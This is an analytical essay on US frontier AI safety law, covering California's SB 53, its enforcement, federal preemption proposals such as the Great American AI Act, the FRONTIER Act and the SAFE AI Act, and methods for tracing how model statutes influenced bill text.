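- Weak rulemaking: the law leaves important details open, and no agency has the power or money to settle them.
- Non-enforcement: officials don't bring cases, or the provision is too vague for them to win one.

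### Enforcement and lawsuits in California

Only California's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking SB 53. Anyone can compare a company's safety framework with what the company does, but outsiders can only complain if the company doesn't follow its framework.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made such a complaint in February 2026. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated as highly capable at hacking. The group alleged that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards in case such a model pursued goals of its own, and that the company hadn't applied them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods.

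To win a case like this, the attorney general would first have to prove what the company had promised. A statute could help by requiring courts to read an ambiguous commitment against the company that wrote it, as they often do with insurance contracts.

Funding may also be a problem, since California's Department of Justice had said its existing budget couldn't cover the work. Officials often investigate in private, so their public silence doesn't show whether they followed up a complaint.

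Companies can also challenge a disclosure law as compelled speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and misinformation. SB 53 also makes companies explain their own policies, so companies could make the same argument against it. The state could answer that whether a model helps someone build a weapon is a question of fact, unlike the definition of hate speech.

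xAI has sued over another California law, AB 2013, which makes developers publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend that law while the case continued. This is mildly encouraging for SB 53, though a safety framework contains more judgement than a list of data sources.

### Three forms of preemption

Congress can displace state law in ways that have very different results. For Illinois's annual audit, the possibilities are:

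- Moratorium: Congress stops states from regulating AI and puts nothing in place of their laws. The audit disappears. Congress considered a moratorium in 2025.
- One-to-one replacement: Congress removes the Illinois audit and requires a federal one. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 comes close to this.
- Federal minimum: Congress requires an audit nationwide, and Illinois can keep or add stricter rules. The SAFE AI Act, which three members of Congress outlined in November 2026, would work this way.

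### The 2025 moratorium and the White House order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium as part of a large budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI, but spared laws that made AI easier to build or use. Future of Privacy Forum recounts that negotiators tried to save the moratorium by shortening it to five years. In July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill. The moratorium was probably hurt by its breadth, since it threatened laws on child safety and faked images as well as frontier AI, and so united groups with little else in common. That December, an attempt to put preemption into the annual defence bill also failed.

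President Trump then tried to act without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with those laws.

An executive order can't displace a state law by itself, so the task force needs a ground that courts will accept. Two Supreme Court cases about California pork show how much a state law's survival depends on Congress. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Court struck down a state ban on selling meat from animals that couldn't walk, because a federal law on slaughterhouses expressly preempted it. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it upheld a state ban on selling pork from pigs kept in tiny cages. Congress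 had passed no law on the subject, and the producers could argue only that California was burdening trade between states. Until Congress acts, SB 53 is in a similar position to the law upheld in *Ross*.

The Justice Department entered its first major case over a state AI law in April 2026, when it joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Colorado soon replaced that law with what Bullock calls less onerous and more business-friendly requirements. The lawsuit may have added pressure, but legislators had already postponed the old law, and businesses were pushing them to rewrite it.

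In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a national AI law. States would lose the power to regulate AI development but keep their general laws, such as those against fraud, and control over their own use of AI. The White House didn't want a new federal agency to write AI rules. For catastrophic risk, the proposal was therefore closer to a moratorium on state rules than to a federal replacement for them.

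### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan proposed a much larger trade in June. Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, accepted federal safety duties, and Trahan accepted preemption. Bullock reports that Trahan cited the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model as a reason for backing the bill.

Their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, was 269 pages long, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Much of it dealt with jobs, education, cybersecurity and research. Its frontier AI provisions combined published frameworks and incident reports with licensed private auditors. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have run the system with a budget of up to $100 million a year, about fifty times what California's Department of Justice wanted for SB 53.

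In return, for three years states could not have enforced any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. They could still have regulated how people use and deploy AI, a distinction Ball's draft statute also makes.

Bullock explains why that phrase could reach far beyond the three frontier laws. A court could apply either of two tests:

1. A facial test asks whether the state law names AI development as its subject. A 2003 federal law on spam works roughly this way, because it displaces state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email.
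2. A functional test asks what the law makes companies do. The 2012 pork ban failed under this approach. It regulated sales on paper, but the court treated it as an order to slaughterhouses.

Suppose a state forbids companies to offer children a chatbot that encourages self-harm. As written, the law covers a service already on the market. But a court using the functional test might treat it as regulating development and strike it down if a company can comply only by retraining its model. The law is more likely to survive if filtering the chatbot's replies is enough to comply.

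Bullock expects courts to use something like the functional test. He thinks the draft would almost certainly have displaced AB 2013, Colorado's new law and parts of a Texas law that bans building AI to produce child sexual abuse material. The status of many state laws on children's chatbots would have been uncertain. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concludes that the clause could reach several state laws besides the three on frontier AI.

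The dates were also unfavourable to the states. If Congress had enacted the draft on 1 January 2027, the ban on state laws would apparently have started at once. Companies would have had until January 2028 to publish their federal frameworks, and both the federal duty and the ban would have ended in January 2030. States would have given up three years of their own rules for two years of federal ones. A drafter can avoid this one-year gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement starts.

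*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption clause.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published its own plan for a federal framework at about the same time. The plan would create national duties like those in the state laws, along with tests for severe risks and outside audits. It would also tie government purchases of AI to safety requirements through a "procurement gate".

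The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the blueprint lists its measures without saying which must come first. Auditors can't check a company against a standard until that standard exists, and readers can't compare two companies' reports until both use the same measurements. Many of these standards and measurements don't exist yet. If Congress overrode state law as soon as it passed such a plan, the national duties might have little content for years.

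OpenAI has its own interest in such a plan, though that doesn't make a single standard a bad idea. The company already has to follow California's rules, so it would lose little if they became national, and it would gain protection from stricter state laws.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, seven weeks after the draft. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents the bill as a way to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations".

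The bill has three tiers of duties. Every frontier developer must report on its new models and on safety incidents. Large developers must also have a framework and a yearly compliance audit. Only the very largest must also have a licensed organisation judge whether the framework is good enough.

The sponsors narrowed preemption to match these duties. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, states couldn't impose new transparency, auditing or incident-reporting obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk. They would keep their general laws, rules on how people use AI, laws protecting minors and control over what they buy.

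This won over several critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to preemption in the draft, now backs the bill. King quotes Nathan Calvin, by then at Encode, calling the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft, and Bullock calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the loss of state safeguards.

The summary from Trahan's office is unclear about whether the ban covers existing laws. It describes a ban on "new substantive obligations", which could mean that SB 53 survives because California enacted it earlier. But it also names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the clause's targets. The June draft was clearer, because it barred states from "continuing in effect" or enforcing a covered law. A federal drafter should use those words if Congress means to displace existing laws, and list the surviving laws by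 name if it doesn't.

The summary also mentions no expiry date for the ban on state rules, which would have lasted three years under the June draft. The July bill blocks a much narrower set of state laws, but apparently does so permanently.

Read literally, the federal bill leaves states more room than the debate suggests. A state might still be able to ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk, as the early RAISE bill proposed, because such a ban is not a rule on transparency, audits or incident reports. Developers would argue that the ban conflicted with the federal system as a whole. A state could also refuse to buy AI from companies that hadn't passed a strict outside audit, because the federal bill preserves state purchasing rules.

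### What federal rules would add, and what preemption would cost

The best argument for a federal law is that state laws on audits and disclosure are too limited to work alone. A federal agency with rulemaking power could write the auditing standards that Illinois lacks. It could also make a company add detail to a vague framework, which California can't do.

Bullock also argues that if AI becomes a serious threat to national security within a few years, the federal government will have to handle it, because states lack the expertise and the legal authority. A competent regulator takes years to build, so Bullock thinks Congress should start one before the emergency. By this argument, even a badly run office would leave a later administration with powers it could use.

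This case depends on an agency that can do the work, and the FRONTIER Act does little to create one. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the bill uses a definition to create the Under Secretary who would write the rules, and has no section that sets up an office. The bill also omits the June draft's $100 million a year and its power to pay technical experts above normal government rates. Yet the Under Secretary would have to issue three sets of rules within 180 days.

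If those rules came late, the federal duties would be nearly as vague as the state ones they replaced. State attorneys general who opt in could sue under the bill, which partly guards against lax federal enforcement, but they couldn't write the missing standards. Congress could delay preemption until the rules are final and the office has its budget.

A court could also strike down a provision after it becomes law. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a bold bet" to displace named state laws when the federal version might not survive a legal challenge. If a court struck down the federal disclosure duty as compelled speech but kept the preemption clause, developers would have neither the federal duty nor the state duties it replaced. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence that ends preemption of any state duty whose federal replacement a court blocks.

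Bullock's case against broad preemption concerns future laws more than existing ones. SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 are first steps, and states have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has. As models become more dangerous, states might pass rules in 2027 or 2028 that were politically impossible in 2026. Broad preemption would block those rules and could leave the country with its 2026 framework indefinitely. Bullock therefore judged the June draft harmful overall, despite considering its safety provisions the best yet proposed.

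King replies that separate state laws can duplicate each other or conflict, which might force a company to build different products for different states. There is little sign of this in frontier AI so far, because the three laws are nearly identical. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours, as New York requires, also meets California's 15-day deadline. The patchwork argument is mostly about what states might do next. It would be much stronger if one state required a company to publish something that another made it keep secret.

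Replacing each state duty with a corresponding federal one is a fair trade when the federal duty is at least as strong, is adequately funded and starts before the state duty ends. The June draft didn't meet the last condition, and the July bill provides too little money.

### The Senate talks

In September Reuters reported on a third approach, which Stan summarises. Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (who chairs the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) led the talks. Their draft included the power to block unsafe releases and a duty on developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also have overridden state AI laws.

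A federal duty of care would have restored something close to the reasonableness standard that California and New York dropped. That could make even fairly broad preemption worthwhile, depending on which state laws the senators meant to override and who would test the models. The senators hadn't published either detail. The main dispute was over testing, and Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test the models. By the end of September the talks had stalled.

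### The November proposals and the new Congress

On 19 November two House proposals moved to a federal minimum. One was Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which leaves stronger state laws in place, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service.

The other was the SAFE AI Act, which Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy outlined. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes required safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wants to leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. The sponsors were still taking advice on the bill's wording.

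The table compares how the federal texts affect state provisions. Where a text doesn't address a provision directly, the entry is an interpretation of the text's general terms.

| State provision | Great American AI Act, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's revision and SAFE AI Act outline, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks (all three states) | Strengthened by optional minimum standards, but only until the act expires | Strengthened by compulsory minimum standards | Kept, with a federal duty added |
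| Incident reports (all three) | Mixed: no injury needed, but no deception category, and 15 days replaces New York's 72 hours | Strengthened: no injury needed for theft of weights or loss of control, and 72 hours | Kept; Trahan's revision adds near misses |
| Annual audit (Illinois) | Strengthened: licensed auditors, every six months, who also judge the framework | Replaced by a similar audit; strengthened for the very largest developers | Kept, with a federal outside check added |
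| Whistleblower protection (California, Illinois) | Probably kept; federal protection added for reports of lawbreaking | Probably kept; nothing added | Kept |
| Ownership filings (New York, Illinois) | At risk, with no federal equivalent | Replaced by a federal registry | Kept |
| Other rules for developers, such as AB 2013 | Mostly removed, with no replacement | Kept | Kept |
| Stricter state rules in future | Blocked for three years if they regulate development | Blocked on transparency, audits and incident reports | Allowed |

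The 2025 moratorium would have removed nearly everything in the first column. The Senate draft can't be placed in the table without a published text.

As of September, the FRONTIER Act had gone no further than two House committees, according to LegiScan. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the new Congress.

The harder problem for the November proposals is political. Obernolte and much of the industry stood to gain preemption from a federal safety law, and a federal minimum would not provide it. Obernolte hadn't formally joined Trahan's revision by early December, and the White House had asked Congress for preemption. Maloy's support shows that at least one Republican will accept a minimum. The sponsors will need many more, or a president willing to sign a law that adds federal duties without removing state ones.

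Unless Congress or a court intervenes first, RAISE takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the largest developers will then have to follow two state frontier AI laws.

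## Judging whether a draft made the difference

A duty can appear in a model statute and later in a law even if the legislators never saw the model statute. A careful test of influence has six steps:

1. Fix the dates. Use the day each version of a text came out, not the day a law took effect. A draft can't be the source of a clause that was already public.
2. Compare the wording. Odd phrases, lists in the same order and shared mistakes count for more than shared ideas.
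3. Follow every version of the bill. A clause may match a version that legislators later changed.
4. Find out who supplied the text. The best evidence is a dated message with the clause attached.
5. Look for an earlier text that both drafters could have copied.
6. Ask what would have passed without the draft. Compare the bill before and after its author received the draft, or look at similar legislatures that never received it.

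The fourth step is often the hardest, partly because Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act and California's open records law for its legislature exempts preliminary drafts and members' correspondence. A bill's findings sometimes help. The findings in *California SB 53* (2025), for example, cite the governor's expert report and testimony from hearings. Claims about who deserves credit are weaker evidence, because advocacy groups want to impress donors and legislators want to look independent.

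### Common sources and shared mistakes

SB 1047 and SB 53 both use a definition of AI that begins "an engineered or machine-based system that varies in its level of autonomy". Senator Wiener wrote both bills, but the shared wording doesn't show that SB 53 got the definition from SB 1047, which may itself have borrowed it. *The definition of 'Artificial Intelligence' in SB 1047* (2024) reports, citing a California privacy committee, that SB 1047 took its definition from AB 2885, a bill meant to standardise the term across state law. Garcia and Tursman, in a handbook of AI definitions for Aspen Digital, trace SB 1047's version further back, to the OECD.

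When a phrase appears in more than one earlier text, other clauses can sometimes show which one the drafters used. A bill before the Massachusetts Legislature defines a computing cluster as machines "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 gigabits per second", a phrase found in both SB 1047 and President Biden's 2023 executive order. The Massachusetts bill also has SB 1047's $100 million cost test, which the order lacked, so the bill's drafters almost certainly worked from SB 1047.

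Mistakes in copying are even better evidence of where a bill's text came from. The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 protects licensed auditors from most lawsuits. It requires anyone who sues to describe misconduct relating to "the covered countermeasure administered to or used by the person". This wording doesn't fit, because AI auditors don't administer countermeasures. It comes from a 2005 law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products, and whoever adapted that law for AI failed to change the phrase.

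### What studies of copied bills can show

In *Text as Policy* (2020), Fridolin Linder, Bruce Desmarais and colleagues used a program to compare the wording of about 500,000 bills from US state legislatures. The program lines up two bills and looks for the highest-scoring passages, adding points where words match in sequence and subtracting points for mismatches and gaps. Pairs of bills scored higher when their sponsors had similar politics, and when the National Conference of State Legislatures had listed them under the same policy. States that tend to adopt each other's policies also shared more text. The program therefore seems to measure similarity in policy, but it doesn't show who copied whom.

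In 2019, USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity compared nearly a million bills with known model legislation. They found more than 10,000 bills from an eight-year period that legislators had copied almost entirely, of which more than 2,100, or about 21%, became law. State legislatures pass something like a fifth of all bills, so this rate isn't evidence that copying a model helps a bill pass.

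In *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, also from 2019, Joshua Jansa, Eric Hansen and Virginia Gray studied twelve policies as they spread between states. Legislatures with less staff, time and pay copied more of the text. California and New York have two of the best-resourced legislatures in the country, so their staff are more likely to rewrite what they borrow. A matching program would miss some of that borrowing.

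For AI, Garcia and Tursman come closest to such a study. They sort legal definitions of AI into four families, which descend from a US defence act, the OECD, a proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act and the EU AI Act. They find that drafters often reuse a definition whole or with light changes, without knowing the assumptions behind it. They rely on close reading and don't measure how often copied clauses pass. There seems to be no large statistical study of frontier AI bills. With so few bills, close reading is probably the better method for now.

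A close match between two texts can almost rule out coincidence without helping to show whether one drafter copied the other or both copied a third text. Suppose an investigator starts out thinking that direct copying is 30% likely, a common source 30%, and independent work 40%. The investigator then finds a long run of shared words, which might occur half the time under either kind of copying but only once in a thousand times if the drafters worked independently. The probability of independent work falls to about 0.1%, while direct copying and a common source each rise to about 50% and remain equally likely.

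### Ball's draft, and where its parts came from

Dean Ball's draft statute is a good test case because he has explained some of its origins. SB 53 reached its final wording on 5 September 2025, and Governor Newsom signed it at the end of the month. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Be It Enacted* (2025), a copy of the essay in which Ball introduced his draft, is dated 2 October. The Great American AI Act draft came out on 4 June 2026.

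Under Ball's proposal, large developers would have to disclose the safety framework and the document on model behaviour described earlier, which Ball calls a "model spec". The model spec would also have to explain whose instructions the model follows when they conflict and how the company protects children. In return, for three years states couldn't put new duties on developers in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health.

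The two duties have different thresholds because they suit different companies. Ball gives two examples in *Be It Enacted*, the version of the essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Character.AI, which makes popular companion chatbots, probably has enough users to need a model spec but doesn't spend enough on research to need a framework. Safe Superintelligence spends heavily on research but has no public product, so it would need only the framework.

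Ball writes that the framework duty "builds off a recently signed California law", so here the legislature influenced the model statute. Ball's interest in the idea goes back further. While California was still considering SB 1047, Ball co-wrote a federal bill to override state laws like it, according to From the New World's *Making SB 1047 Illegal*. Later, on a Lawfare podcast, Ball called transparency about safety plans one of the smart ideas to come out of SB 1047. The model spec duty draws on the work of Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, and on a 2025 executive order that Ball helped to draft.

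### Three texts compared

| | SB 53, September 2025 | Ball, October 2025 | Great American AI Act, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | "more than 50 people" | "more than 100 people" | "more than 50 people" |
| Model acting alone | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | "limited human intervention" | "no meaningful human oversight or intervention" |
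| Crimes that count | "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" | Any that require "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence" | "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" |
| Loss of control | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | "evading the control of its developer or user" | "evading control of such developer or a user" |
| Theft of weights as an incident | Only if someone dies or is hurt | No injury needed | No injury needed |
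| Who is a developer | Anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model | Anyone who "determines training or fine-tuning objectives" and directs the work | Close to SB 53 for safety duties; close to Ball for the limit on state law |
| Limit on state law | None | Three years, four subjects | Three years, any law "specifically regulating" development |

Ball's risk definitions are clearly related to SB 53's, but they fit the July 2025 version better than the law Newsom signed. A July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives that version's threshold as more than 100 deaths. Ball also defines "dangerous capability" separately, as SB 53 did until legislators merged the term into "catastrophic risk". The committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists that change. Like the July text, Ball's draft would require companies to report stolen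 weights even if no one had been hurt.

Ball therefore probably worked from an earlier version of the bill, perhaps in notes made over the summer. The June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act also used a threshold of 100, but with a different list of incidents. Someone who compared Ball's draft only with the signed law might credit Ball with strengthening rules that the draft had kept from the earlier version. Ball does appear to have added one incident category, the first time a model crosses a danger threshold in the company's framework. The federal draft doesn't include it.

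The federal safety provisions follow California's much more closely than Ball's. Both SB 53 and the text from the U.S. House of Representatives list ten topics that a framework must cover, and nine of them appear in the same position in both. The third topic differs. In SB 53 it is how the company applies mitigations (precautions against the risks it finds), while in the federal text it is how the company assesses its models. Yet the next two federal items refer to "such mitigation", which looks like a leftover from California's list. Bullock compared the transparency provisions and reached the same conclusion about the source.

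California's law is also a more likely source for the federal draft than New York's or Illinois's, although all three use similar wording. The federal draft has California's deadline for incident reports rather than New York's, and Future of Privacy Forum points out that the draft omits the ownership filings that New York and Illinois require.

A text-matching program might underestimate this borrowing because House drafters put California's text into their own style. For example, they changed "intended uses" to "intended utilization". But they kept the definition of a frontier model nearly intact. Both the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* and the federal version count computation for the original training run "and for any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning".

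The section on state law, by contrast, has a definition of a developer that shares a run of 17 words with Ball's, not counting the standard opening. The next sentence, on people who fine-tune someone else's model, matches Ball's except that the federal text twice adds "artificial intelligence" before "model". The federal definition of "development" then turns the same phrases into a list of activities. SB 53 contains no similar language.

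### What the match doesn't prove

Whoever wrote that section probably worked from Ball's definition or its source. That doesn't show that Ball supplied it, since a staff member could have copied it from the internet, or both texts could have taken it from an earlier proposal. Ball's 2024 bill is an obvious place to look for one.

Both drafts limit state law for three years, but this is weaker evidence of influence than it seems. In Ball's draft, only that limit expires, and the disclosure duties are permanent. In the federal draft, the safety duties, the audits and the new federal centre also expire after three years. Its drafters may have chosen three years for the whole scheme and applied it to state law for consistency.

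The sponsors' own accounts don't settle whether an outside draft shaped the bill. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte's office attributes the draft to collaboration between the two members. The section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names no outside source for any section. The file name printed on every page of the draft includes a shortened form of Obernolte's name, which shows whom the House drafters were working for but not who supplied the wording.

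Congress would probably have seen a clause like this without Ball. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, and any bill that limits state rules on AI development has to define development. The two most distinctive parts of Ball's draft, the model spec and the guidance to courts on liability, don't appear in Trahan's summary.

The wording could still have mattered. Under the shared definition, a hospital group that fine-tunes a model to sort emergency patients is that model's developer. A state law that makes hospitals test such models before using them might then count as a law on AI development, in which case the federal act would override it.

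The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 is better evidence that Ball's draft affected a safety provision. Its spending test closely resembles Ball's, as described earlier, and the bill summary from Trahan's office describes a ban on "new substantive obligations", a phrase that also appears in Ball's clause on state law. The spending test changes which companies have the heavier duties. A company with $200 million in revenue and $3 billion in AI spending would be a large developer only under the July bill, while a company with $600 million in revenue and little AI spending would be one only under the June draft. If a dated message showed that the sponsors took the test from Ball, we could conclude that Ball's draft changed the substance of the bill, though not yet the law.

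### Three explanations for similar laws

If legislators took provisions from model drafts, that would explain why their laws are similar. Ball's definition is good evidence that they did, but it concerns state powers, not safety. A better example on safety is the private verification scheme in the federal drafts, which resembles a 2019 academic proposal. The Center for AI Policy's permits are a counterexample, because no American frontier law includes them.

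Companies' own practice is a simpler explanation for why laws require safety frameworks. Anthropic published its first one five months before Wiener introduced SB 1047. One of Ball's arguments for the requirement is that most frontier developers already write such documents. But existing practice doesn't explain the Illinois audit requirement, or California's rule requiring companies to report incidents to an emergency office.

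CSIS argues that the texts evolved together because many of the same people worked on them, a process it calls coevolution. Yoshua Bengio and Rishi Bommasani both helped write the EU's code. In California, Bengio publicly supported SB 1047, and Bommasani co-wrote the expert report that Newsom commissioned. The same few companies commented on nearly every text. CSIS prefers coevolution to the theory that Europe exported its rules, because Biden's executive order set out much of the approach before the EU had agreed on its rules.

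These connections show only that people had the opportunity to spread ideas. Coevolution is also hard to disprove, because almost any similarity fits it. The casualty threshold, however, looks more like states copying an enacted law than several texts evolving together. California's legislators cut it from 100 to 50 in September 2025, and by CSIS's account New York, Illinois and Massachusetts later used 50 as well. Shared advocates may still have spread the change from state to state.

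More than one explanation can be true of the same law, so the useful cases are those where they predict different things:

- If model drafts are the source, clauses that no company yet practises should appear in bills soon after a draft comes out. Legislators who never received the draft shouldn't have them.
- If company practice is the source, duties should change after practice does. Suppose most large developers hire outside auditors voluntarily and several states then require audits. That would support this explanation. If the states copy Illinois first, it would count against it.
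- If shared people are the source, similar clauses should appear where those people worked and be rarer elsewhere, even though every legislature can read the same drafts and company policies. Testing this would require lists of who advised each legislator, and when.

### Should outsiders write the law?

Voters elect legislators to write laws, but a wealthy donor can pay an unelected think tank to draft a bill. A busy legislator can then introduce it, and the public may see only the legislator's name. This is more worrying given Jansa and colleagues' finding that the legislatures that copy most have the fewest staff to check what they copy.

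Defenders of model statutes reply that legislators still decide what to introduce, amend and pass. Legislators narrowed SB 53 in more than a dozen ways in its last weeks, so its sponsor organisations clearly didn't control its text. A published draft is also easier to criticise than private advice. Critics went through the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft act section by section.

This reply works less well for unsigned text than for a published draft with a named author, and the Center for AI Policy told legislators' offices that they could leave its name off. Votes are also a weak check if legislators don't know what a borrowed clause does. The California Senate had already passed SB 1047 when *The definition of 'Artificial Intelligence' in SB 1047* argued that the borrowed definition described whole AI systems instead of models, and so failed to cover the largest models. SB 53 still uses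 the same words, now to define an "artificial intelligence model".

If think tanks were kept out, legislators would still get amendments from companies and trade associations. A law that copies companies' existing policies also lets the regulated companies write many of their own rules. The objection is therefore a better argument for disclosure than for a ban on outside drafts.

California already lists the organisations that sponsor a bill. A legislature could also require the bill's author to publish any outside text that staff used, who wrote it, who paid for it and how the bill differs from it. The rule should cover amendments from companies as well as drafts from think tanks. Some lobbyists would switch to giving advice by phone, but statutory definitions are hard to convey that way.
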